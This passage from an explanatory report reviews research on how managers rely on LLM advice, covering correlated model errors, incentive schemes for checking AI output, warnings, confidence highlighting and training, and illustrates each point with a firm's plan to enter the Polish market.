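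People were more likely to follow the AIs' advice when it was unanimous, whether it was right or wrong. In the income task with three AIs, people whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong majority 60% of the time if one AI dissented, but only 21% of the time if none did. People whose first answer was wrong switched to right advice 90% of the time when it was unanimous, compared with 46% when it wasn't. In a test with another 88 people, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

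Following a unanimous panel can be sensible when its members judge independently. If three independent AIs are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree. Three copies of one such AI that always give the same answer are still right only 70% of the time. A manager who sees only three matching answers cannot tell which kind of panel gave them.

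In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) compared groups of different LLMs with groups of copies of the same LLM. The models were small ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they discussed each question in a simulated chat until they agreed. The tasks were to estimate the number of disks in a jar, judge research papers, detect sabotage by an AI agent, and forecast matches at the 2026 football World Cup. In all four tasks, the answer that three different models agreed on was more accurate than the average of their separate answers.

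When the researchers tested three copies of one model on the jars and the papers, the copies did no better after discussion than the average of that model's independent answers. So a firm that runs five instances of one LLM as a "committee" should not expect the benefits of a committee.

The best single model nevertheless beat the mixed group in three of the four tasks. Google's model was best on the jars and the football but least accurate at detecting sabotage, and Anthropic's was best on the papers. A firm that knows which model is best for a task should therefore use that one, but it often won't know in advance. It is also unclear whether the results hold for larger models.

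Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models tend to agree more when both are wrong if they are more accurate or share characteristics. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on nearly every question that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

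These results matter for the 36% of UK business leaders in GWI's survey who said they use one AI to check another's output. Suppose the director asks two LLMs whether to enter a market, and each is right 80% of the time. The value of the second answer depends on how often the second LLM is also wrong when the first is wrong.

| Chance that the second LLM repeats an error | Errors it exposes, out of 20 in 100 recommendations | Chance that the advice is right when both agree |
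|---|---|---|
| **20% (independent)** | 16 | 94% |
| **60%** | 8 | 86% |
| **80%** | 4 | 83% |
| **100%** | 0 | 80% |

If the errors overlap heavily, the director learns little when the LLMs agree. But when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, however much their errors overlap. Her confidence in the original advice should then fall from 80% to 50%, which gives her good reason to open the market report. Asking a second LLM is an easy way to find some of the cases that need checking, but she should not treat its agreement as a check. She would probably learn more by giving the second LLM different evidence, such as Polish import statistics.

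### Who is responsible for a mistake

Adding reviewers can also reduce each reviewer's effort. Suppose two managers review an analysis separately and each finds half of the errors. Together they miss only 25%. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and finds only 30%, they miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, almost as many as one careful reviewer would miss alone.

Many firms have not settled who is responsible for decisions based on AI. ITPro reports that when GWI asked leaders who is to blame if such a decision goes wrong, 34% said responsibility is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output. A manager who expects the provider to take the blame has less reason to check the output, even though the provider knows nothing about her decision.

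Some firms go further and describe the AI as a colleague. For the preliminary paper *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisational or work charts. One manager told the researchers that if an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

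The researchers then tested whether such labels change how managers check work. About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and the analysis includes 813 of them. They had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained planted errors. Managers in the same field received the same documents. Some read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and others that a human employee called Alex had.

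Across all the managers, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. But calling the AI an employee did make a difference among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their charts.

| Managers whose companies list AI agents | Draft from an "AI tool" | Change when the draft came from an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1)** | 0.44 | 0.07 lower |
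| **Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them money** | 50% | 22 points higher |
| **Responsibility assigned to themselves** | 51% | 9 points lower |
| **Responsibility assigned to the AI** | 19% | 8 points higher |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their objections that were correct. The human label did not produce the same pattern, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the results. Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers check a tool's output as if it were their own work but feel that an employee shares responsibility for mistakes. An AI employee cannot lose its job or be taken to court, so no one bears the responsibility that managers assign to it.

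This is suggestive evidence from a fairly small group. If 23% of the managers in the experiment also worked at such companies, only about 60 of them saw each label. The evidence that the label shifted responsibility more in these companies than in others is particularly weak. The descriptions also differed in timing. Managers read that they had "recently started using" the tool, but that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Some may have checked less because they assumed, not unreasonably but without evidence, that ALEX-3 had a good record.

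The additional requests for review may also have been sensible. Managers earned money for requesting another reviewer if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost money if they had caught most of them. In companies with AI agents on their organization charts, those who reviewed the AI employee's work checked less well, but they made the right choice about requesting another reviewer more often, by about 17 percentage points. Whether the firm ends up with more errors then depends on how carefully the next person checks.

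Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms make a named person accountable for each AI agent's work, set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and use further review to supplement careful checking rather than replace it. They did not test these measures, but the example of the two reviewers shows why the measures might help. In the Polish case, the board could make one person answerable for the market figure, even if many colleagues and LLMs had also looked at it.

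## Incentives to check

When the sales director checks the Polish plan, she spends her own time, but the firm gets most of the benefit. Under the earlier checking rule, a check costs c = €400 and is worth p × d × L = 0.1 × 0.5 × €100,000 = €5,000 to the firm, where p is the chance of an error, d is the chance of finding it, and L is the loss avoided. If the director bears only 2% of the loss, through a smaller bonus, the check is worth €100 to her. She therefore skips it, and the firm is €4,600 worse off on average.

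She would check if she bore more than 8% of the loss. Her own cost of checking may also differ from €400. The firm pays for her hours however she spends them, so she gives up either her evening or other work that her boss judges her on.

A firm can try to close this gap in at least four ways.

| Incentive | When the director gains | What the firm has to know |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay for accuracy** | Her final decision is right, whether or not she changed the recommendation | Whether the decision was right |
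| **Pay for independent work** | She works out the answer herself and gets it right | Whether she really did the work |
| **Pay for caught errors** | She finds a mistake in the LLM's analysis | What the LLM wrote, and that it was wrong |
| **Accountability for outcomes** | The decision turns out well and she can defend it | Who decided, and what happened |

### Paying for right answers

People solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles could not answer "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro gave people that option in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026). Everyone answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, an LLM that got these questions wrong almost every time. Stronger models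 often got most of them right, but the researchers wanted a bad adviser so that nobody could call it sensible to follow the advice.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the LLM. In the second, which used recorded answers because the live tool had sometimes failed, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". Each cell below shows the result without these stakes, then the result with them.

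| Experiment | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants read the pay rule once (812 people)** | "I don't know" | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% |
| | Right answers | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| **They saw a reminder at every question (843)** | "I don't know" | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% |
| | Right answers | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| **Same, but the AI's answer appeared automatically (853)** | "I don't know" | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% |
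| | Right answers | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the second of these experiments) and got more answers right. But they still did much worse than people without AI and rarely admitted that they did not know. Money increased "I don't know" answers by similar amounts with and without AI, so most of the gap between the two groups remained. The researchers had predicted a smaller increase with AI.

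Under this pay rule, it makes sense to answer only if one is more than 50% sure. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right, losing about 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question. Both groups would have earned more by answering "I don't know" to all six questions.

A sum larger than ten cents might have had more effect. The results also can't show that money made people better at judging advice. Because the LLM was almost always wrong, anyone who simply trusted it less would have scored higher. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for the answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from using a search engine. That would still benefit a firm, since looking things up is a way of checking.

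Participants in these experiments also faced no penalty for answering "I don't know." A director who tells her board that she doesn't know the size of the Polish market may look unprepared, so a bonus for right answers might do even less to make her admit it. The board could encourage her to admit it by offering to pay for a market study when she does.

### Paying for independent work

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which a perfectly rational person relies on the AI too much. She earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ if she works out the answer herself. She will accept the AI's answer whenever

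P(AI is right) ≥ P(she is right) − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a right decision earns the director €1,000, a wrong one costs her €1,000, and working it out takes effort worth €200. The last term is then 0.1. If she would be right 74% of the time and the LLM 65%, she still follows the LLM, because the nine extra percentage points are worth only €180 to her, less than the effort. Better explanations of the LLM's accuracy would not change her mind, since she already knows how accurate it is. A bonus of λ/P(she is right), here about €270 for each answer she works out herself and gets right, would remove the distortion.

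The researchers tested such bonuses by giving 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence level, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a "static" bonus of 3 pence whenever they classified a photograph themselves and got it right. The third earned 3 pence, plus a "dynamic" bonus of 6 pence available only when the AI's confidence was low.

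| | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's answer without solving** | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| **Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer** | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| **Right answers** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| **Pictures finished, out of 30** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Many people with the static bonus seem to have gamed it by clicking "solve" and entering the answer the AI had just shown them. One wrote, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus", even if the AI was right. Some of the answers that matched the AI's must have been honest, because people who solve more pictures themselves will match it more often. But the static group also finished the most pictures, which is hard to explain if they were thinking harder.

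Both bonuses clearly reduced reliance, but the evidence that the dynamic bonus improved decisions is weaker. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain in accuracy as highly significant. However, it is only about a tenth of the typical difference between participants, and with 60 people in each group, a gain that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. On the pictures where people were better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, which is more encouraging but still uncertain for the same reason.

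The dynamic bonus also made the work slower and more tiring. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures finished gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. A firm that screens thousands of invoices might prefer the higher total, while one that makes a few expensive decisions would care more about accuracy.

Gaming the incentive would be even easier in an office. If the firm rewarded the director for writing her own market analysis, she could ask the LLM for one, change the wording and hand it in. The firm would also need to know when the LLM is likely to be wrong. The experiment used the AI's confidence score for this, but an LLM's report on Poland comes with no such score.

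### Paying for caught errors

A firm could instead pay the director for each mistake she finds. Checking is worthwhile to her only if the bonus is at least c / (p × d). If the LLM is wrong 10% of the time, the minimum bonus is €400 / (0.1 × 0.5) = €8,000. If a better LLM is wrong only 2% of the time, the minimum is €40,000.

The firm seldom pays these large sums, because the director finds an error in only 5% of her checks with the older LLM and 1% with the newer one. Her expected pay is €400 per check in both cases. If she dislikes risk, she will want more than that, because with the newer LLM she could check 100 recommendations and still have a 37% chance of finding no errors and earning nothing.

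Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that average pay has to rise too, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because the work they check is almost always right already.

The simple calculation misses this because it assumes the firm can reward caught errors directly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the result, assuming that the firm cannot see how much effort a person makes and pays her only for right final answers. A director who corrects the LLM then earns the same as one who approves a sound recommendation without reading it. Checking raises a director's chance of being right by only p × d, so the firm must still offer €8,000 or €40,000 to make checking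 worthwhile, but it now has to pay that for every right decision.

| | LLM wrong 10% of the time | LLM wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of a check to the firm** | €5,000 | €1,000 |
| **Bonus needed** | €8,000 | €40,000 |
| **Average pay per decision if only caught errors earn it** | €400 | €400 |
| **Average pay per decision if every right decision earns it** | €7,600 | €39,600 |

In the bottom row, nearly all the money goes to decisions the LLM got right anyway. The firm could get the same effort for less by fining her €8,000 or €40,000 for each wrong decision, but the model doesn't allow negative pay, and few employees would sign such a contract.

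Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the average payment needed to motivate checking must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. For more elaborate rules, such as a prize for high overall accuracy, their lower limit grows only with the logarithm of 1/p for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk. When errors fall from 10% to 2%, the first limit grows fivefold and the second by a factor of about 1.7. Both keep growing without bound as errors become rarer. Random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers' answers don't avoid this problem if the firm learns only whether the final answer was right.

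If the firm keeps the LLM's original analysis, it can often see who corrected what and pay a bonus for corrections. But a director who writes the prompts could then earn money by asking careless questions and correcting the answers. She might also report every rounding error, so the firm would have to decide which corrections earn the bonus.

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in the AI's answers to a small, random share of tasks and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects one. If 10% of the tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of €8,000 per catch is enough to motivate checking, however rarely the LLM makes mistakes by itself. The firm can alter a correct answer or reuse a mistake that somebody already caught. Reused mistakes look more natural, but the firm needs a stock of them.

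The researchers tested this with simulated workers on existing survey and protein data, so nobody knows how real employees would react. They also assumed that a person who checks a right answer never rejects it. Real reviewers do reject right answers, and if planted errors make them see more mistakes than the LLM naturally makes, they may become too suspicious of its sound advice. Planted errors would suit contract summaries or invoices, which a firm handles by the hundred, but would hardly suit a one-off document such as its plan for Poland.

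The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI with predictable weaknesses. Suppose the LLM makes two errors in 100 recommendations. If the errors could be in any of the recommendations, the director has to make 100 checks, costing €40,000, to catch one error on average. If she knows that both are among the ten recommendations about foreign markets, she can catch one on average with ten checks costing €4,000, and the bonus needed per caught error falls from €40,000 to €4,000.

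### When firms stop paying for careful work

A firm that cannot afford to keep its employees vigilant may stop trying, even when their vigilance would be worth having. Wharton's summary lists three responses: limiting or delaying the use of AI, relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people attentive. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, had already reached a conclusion similar to the third. In its model, a firm that wants effort from its employee is more likely to leave the decision to her and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

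Relying entirely on the AI makes sense if errors are so rare that a check costs more than it is worth. The paradox concerns cases like the one in the 2% column, where a check is worth €1,000 and costs €400, but the firm cannot get it done by rewarding right answers.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) adds that AI may save more effort on adequate work than on careful work. An LLM can draft a passable market analysis in a minute, but the manager still has to verify it. In an example that applies their model, a correct analysis is worth €50,000 to the firm and a wrong one is worth nothing. Careful work is always correct, and adequate work is correct 90% of the time. The firm cannot see which kind of work the manager did, so when it wants careful work, it pays her only if the analysis is correct.

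| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort cost of careful work** | €1,000 | €900 |
| **Effort cost of adequate work** | €600 | €100 |
| **Pay needed to make careful work worthwhile** | €4,000 | €8,000 |
| **Firm's profit if it pays for careful work** | €46,000 | €42,000 |
| **Firm's profit if it accepts adequate work** | €44,400 | €44,900 |

The pay in the third row is the difference in effort divided by 10%, the share of cases in which care changes the result. Before AI, the firm pays for careful work and earns €46,000. With AI, accepting adequate work is more profitable than paying for careful work, but the firm earns only €44,900, and the manager loses the €3,000 by which her pay exceeded her effort. Both are worse off, although AI made each kind of work easier. Fahn and colleagues show that when workers can adopt AI on their own, they will do so even if the eventual result harms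 both them and the firm.

This result is theoretical and depends on AI saving less effort on careful work. A tool that made verification easier, for example by opening the cited page of a market report, could have the opposite effect. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, reach a different result for wages from a similar mechanism. Better AI raises the chance that an investment succeeds even when the worker shirks, so a firm that still wants effort has to pay the worker more.

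### Answering for the result

People may also check because they expect to be held accountable for a decision. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which found that people accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids and less often accepted a recommendation that other evidence contradicted.

Those people were accountable for accuracy on a set task, whereas people in business are usually judged on how things turn out. By the time the director learns whether entering Poland succeeded, exchange rates or a new competitor may have affected the result more than her check did. A director who fears blame may reject sound advice to enter, because a failed entry is easier to see than a missed opportunity. Or she may follow the LLM because its analysis gives her a defence.

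Incentives had mixed results at a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide on applications after seeing an AI's recommendation. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), officers add more to profits when they use "soft" information, which is hard to record as data. Judging officers on both the quantity and the quality of the loans they approved made this information more valuable and reduced the harm from officers pursuing their own interests, but it increased the harm from mental fatigue and algorithm aversion. These findings come from company records, not a trial, so other differences between officers may explain some of them.

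Accountability for results can also magnify small differences in skill between employees. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) use a mathematical model and find that tiny differences in the ability to verify AI output can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a manager loses €10,000 of her bonus for each error that gets through, errors occur 10% of the time, and a check costs her €400. Checking pays if she finds more than 40% of errors. A manager who can find 41% will therefore check everything, while a colleague who can find 39% will check nothing. Holding both accountable for results would turn a two-point difference in skill into a 41-point difference in the share of errors they find.

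Blaming an employee for an error that nobody could have found only moves the loss from the firm to the employee. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about legal liability for harm from an AI system's false statements. It finds that holding the organisation that operates the system liable, rather than the developer, can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system.

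A board could instead hold the director responsible for the check itself. It might refuse to discuss the Polish plan until she attaches the page of the market report that contains the figure. The contracting paradox depends on effort that the firm cannot see. Once the firm can see the check, it can pay €400 for it however rare errors are, without waiting three years. She could still attach the page without reading the table's heading, but another director might read the heading.

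### What people paid for results prefer not to know

Paying people for results can make them want some information less. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) describes a decision about real money, in which participants chose whether a private US lender should make one or both of two $10,000 loans. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. According to a summary of the design, the others received $1.00, but only if borrowers repaid. Before deciding, participants could see an AI's prediction of the risk, its explanation, both or neither.

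People whose bonus depended on repayment sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial or when the borrowers' race and gender were hidden, so people were not just saving effort. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, since participants who did not know that the profitable recommendation discriminated could follow it with a clearer conscience.

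These participants made no mistake as measured by profit. The harm fell on the borrowers, and a real lender might later face a discrimination case. Similarly, a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on savings may ask an LLM for the cheapest supplier and skip the paragraph on why it is so cheap. Her firm could reward compliance as well as savings, or require her to read that paragraph, but Chan's experiment included neither measure.

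### Effort and judgement

Most of these incentives change how much effort people put in. There is much less evidence that they help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, the dynamic bonus made people less likely to accept the AI's answer without solving the picture themselves. The share of answers accepted this way fell from 22% to 13% on pictures where humans were better, and from 73% to 52% on pictures where the AI was better. If the bonus had made people more selective, the share should have fallen more where humans were better. Accuracy on the pictures where the AI was better still rose from 81% to 87%, partly because many people who chose to solve a picture ended up giving the AI's answer.

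People's limited selectivity in accepting the AI's answers came largely from the pay scheme. They accepted 10% of the answers when a bonus was available and 45% when it was not, so the researchers were in effect telling them which answers to check. A firm can do the same only if it knows where its LLM tends to fail.

The best evidence of improved judgement still comes from the puzzle experiment by Shaw and Nave, which combined the reward with immediate feedback. Feedback on a decision like the one about Poland is slow, so the firm would do better to pay for a visible check of the market figure than to promise the director a share of the profits.

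## Warnings, forced reflection and dividing the cases

A warning costs a firm much less than a bonus, because the firm writes it once and shows it to every employee. But "AI can make mistakes" appears under both sound and flawed analyses, so it can make the sales director follow the LLM less often overall but can't help her decide which recommendations to override.

More specific warnings can help with that choice. The firm can warn managers about a kind of task the LLM often gets wrong, such as estimating market sizes. Or the software can mark a doubtful claim, such as a single figure in the Polish forecast. In the table, an imaginary LLM makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, ten of them wrong. A manager who follows them all makes 90 right decisions.

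| | Recommendations it covers | Wrong ones among them | Right decisions if she overrides all it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General warning** | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Warning about market forecasts** | 20 | 6 (30%) | 82 |
| **Marks on doubtful figures** | 10 | 6 (60%) | 92 |

Only the marks are accurate enough to make overriding worthwhile on its own, and only barely. The warning about forecasts is still useful because she can use it to decide what to check. Checking a forecast is worth three times as much as checking a recommendation picked at random.

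A general warning can do some good if the reader overestimates the LLM, since someone who thinks it is never wrong has no reason to check its answers. But most people who use a chatbot at work have already heard that it makes mistakes, and the usual notice gives no error rate.

### General warnings

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After students chose one, they saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT in favor of the other and could switch. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it.

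The trial does not measure overreliance or underreliance, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so neither answer was clearly wrong. The students also followed the advice so rarely that the notice could not have reduced their reliance on it by much. The result is imprecise too, since the notice could have more than halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them (95% interval 0.46 to 2.59).

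Bo and colleagues tested a warning on people who followed the AI more. In their experiment with LSAT questions and jars of beans, about 100 people saw GPT-4o's plain advice, and three other groups of about the same size saw altered versions. One version ended with a disclaimer telling readers to verify the information because the LLM might not have full information about their situation. Another highlighted words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. The third gave arguments for an answer without stating it. The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

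| | Followed wrong advice (overreliance) | Rejected right advice (underreliance) |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain advice** | 56% | 34% |
| **Disclaimer** | 44% | 29% |
| **Doubtful words highlighted** | 38% | 48% |
| **Answer left unstated** | 37% | 42% |

Only the disclaimer reduced both kinds of error. Bo and colleagues divide the rate at which people follow helpful advice by the rate at which they follow harmful advice, and with the disclaimer this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same sentence whether the advice was right or wrong. Perhaps it made people read all the advice more carefully, which helped them tell good from bad.

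Chance is at least as good an explanation for the LSAT result. The researchers tested this ratio 12 times, across three versions of the advice and several ways of scoring the two tasks, and did not correct for the number of tests. With that many tests, one result at p = 0.04 would not be surprising even if none of the versions worked. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and no version significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. The results better fit the researchers' own summary, that such measures generally fail to improve appropriate reliance, although the LSAT result could be cited as evidence that disclaimers work.

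Even if the disclaimer did help, each person saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning after a while, as hospital staff do with frequent false alarms. A manager who uses an LLM every day might see the same sentence thousands of times a year.

Stronger appeals may do harm. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, summarises two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. This would happen if people rejected good advice along with bad, as the suspicious manager did.

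*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reviews 18 studies from the perspective of firms and public bodies that offer people an AI adviser. It finds that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. It also separates three things a warning might change: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it and whether they act on it. Nearly all the studies measured whether people acted on the answer, but few measured doubt directly. In one study, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. A firm that surveyed its managers after adding a notice could therefore find more scepticism and wrongly conclude that they were catching more errors.

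Some notices exist mainly to protect the organisation that displays them, but according to the review, they probably don't protect it much. The review cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

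### Warnings about a task and marks on a claim

There is less research on warnings about particular kinds of task, but the results are more encouraging. The review describes a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who read descriptions of where an AI tends to fail became better at detecting its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three domains. However, no study in the review compared risky and less risky topics in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether people would read a market forecast more closely than a contract summary because they know forecasts are riskier. A firm would also have to record its LLM's errors by type of task to find out where it fails.

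Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested marking individual numbers in an LLM's answers. Participants played the owner of a delivery service and had to choose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment with 90 people, LLM users took about half as long as people using an ordinary search engine and did equally well on four easy comparisons. On a fifth, the LLM tended to confuse cargo space with the seats up and cargo space with the seats down, and 47% of LLM users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users.

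In the second experiment, 120 people used an LLM for two easy comparisons and one hard one. Some saw a red mark on any measurement the LLM had given a probability of 50% or less. Others also saw green marks on the rest, and a control group saw plain text. On the hard comparison, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours.

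The improvement came from follow-up questions. In the control group, 19 people began by asking the LLM for the full comparison, and only two asked a useful follow-up question, whether the first answer was right or wrong. Among people who saw the marks, 5 of 24 followed up on the second comparison, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 on the third, where it was wrong. They checked more when the answer was wrong, rather than becoming more suspicious of every answer. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was about the same in all three groups, which suggests that the marks did not make people reject good answers. People who saw the marks rated the tool slightly lower, though the differences could be due to chance.

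The conditions favoured the marks, however. The researchers had given the LLM the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the hard comparison. The red marks therefore tended to fall on wrong figures, and anyone who asked again got the right ones. An office LLM that misreads a report may well misread it again. The marks also mostly just stopped people from being misled, as 58% is not much better than the 50% that people would get by tossing a coin between two cars.

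Bo and colleagues' highlighting also used the LLM's own probabilities, but worked less well. It reduced agreement with wrong LSAT advice by 18 percentage points and with right advice by 14, though the second drop could be due to chance. In a choice between two options, these changes improve decisions only if the LLM is wrong in more than 44% of disagreements. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the LLM was wrong in 12 of 34 disagreements (35%), so the same changes would have made the manager's decisions worse.

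The difference may be partly due to what was marked. A low probability for a measurement suggests that the number is unreliable, while a low probability for a word in an argument may mean only that several other words would have worked as well. Marks are also most useful on something the reader can check. Spatharioti and colleagues' participants could look the number up again, but Bo and colleagues asked theirs not to consult anything else.

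Green marks can also give people false reassurance. An LLM that had copied the Polish market figure correctly from the wrong table would probably have assigned it high confidence and marked it green.

### Training

A firm could also teach its managers how LLMs go wrong. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a similar lesson on secondary-school students. Some of them read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it does badly and how to use it. They and a control group then solved mathematical puzzles with advice attributed to ChatGPT, which was wrong half of the time. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the lesson did not significantly reduce overreliance and increased underreliance. Like a general warning, it seems to have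 taught students that ChatGPT makes mistakes without helping them recognise when it does.

Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave a two-hour workshop to pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

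| | Without workshop | With workshop |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted an incomplete prompt** | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| **Accepted a complete prompt** | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| **Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt** | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The pupils from the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly better marks. The result on follow-up questions is the strongest and the most relevant to a director who has received a vague answer. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop, so the classes may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources, which the Polish plan needed.

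Longer training does not fully prevent overreliance either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those whose GPT-4o suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had none. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

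### Making people think first

Forced reflection makes people do some work before they can use the AI's advice on a decision, whereas training tries to change how they think about AI in general. Buçinca and colleagues introduced forced reflection to research on AI advice in 2021, as "cognitive forcing functions", in an experiment on nutrition decisions. Their designs made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. People overrelied less with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

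In a newer test, Bo and colleagues left the answer out of the advice. On the LSAT questions, GPT-4o argued for an option without naming it, so readers had to work out which one it meant. For the jars, the advice gave every step of the calculation except the last. The LSAT readers followed wrong advice less often. They also followed correct advice less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

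The drawback is clearer in the results for the jars. With plain advice, people moved more than halfway towards the AI's number 80% of the time when it would have improved their estimate, and 61% of the time when it would not. When they had to do the last step themselves, both figures were 45%. They used the advice less and apparently no longer distinguished good advice from bad, although this second change was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time spent on their first answer. People rated all three altered versions less helpful than the plain advice.

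These results may understate what forced reflection can do, because everyone in the experiment had already answered once alone. Bo and colleagues point out that this is itself a way of forcing people to think. The comparison therefore shows what a second form of forced reflection adds to the first, whereas a manager who normally reads the LLM's answer before forming a view has had neither.

The kind of work the software asks for also matters. Doing the last multiplication in the Polish forecast would not help the director, because she would be multiplying the wrong market figure. If the software instead asked her to estimate how many coffee machines Poles buy each year, she could work it out from Danish sales and the two populations. The LLM's figure, five times too high, might then stand out. Her estimate would be rough, but it would not depend on the LLM's market reports. Nobody has tested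 this on market forecasts, and it would take up her time on every plan, including the sound ones.

### Evidence in place of an explanation

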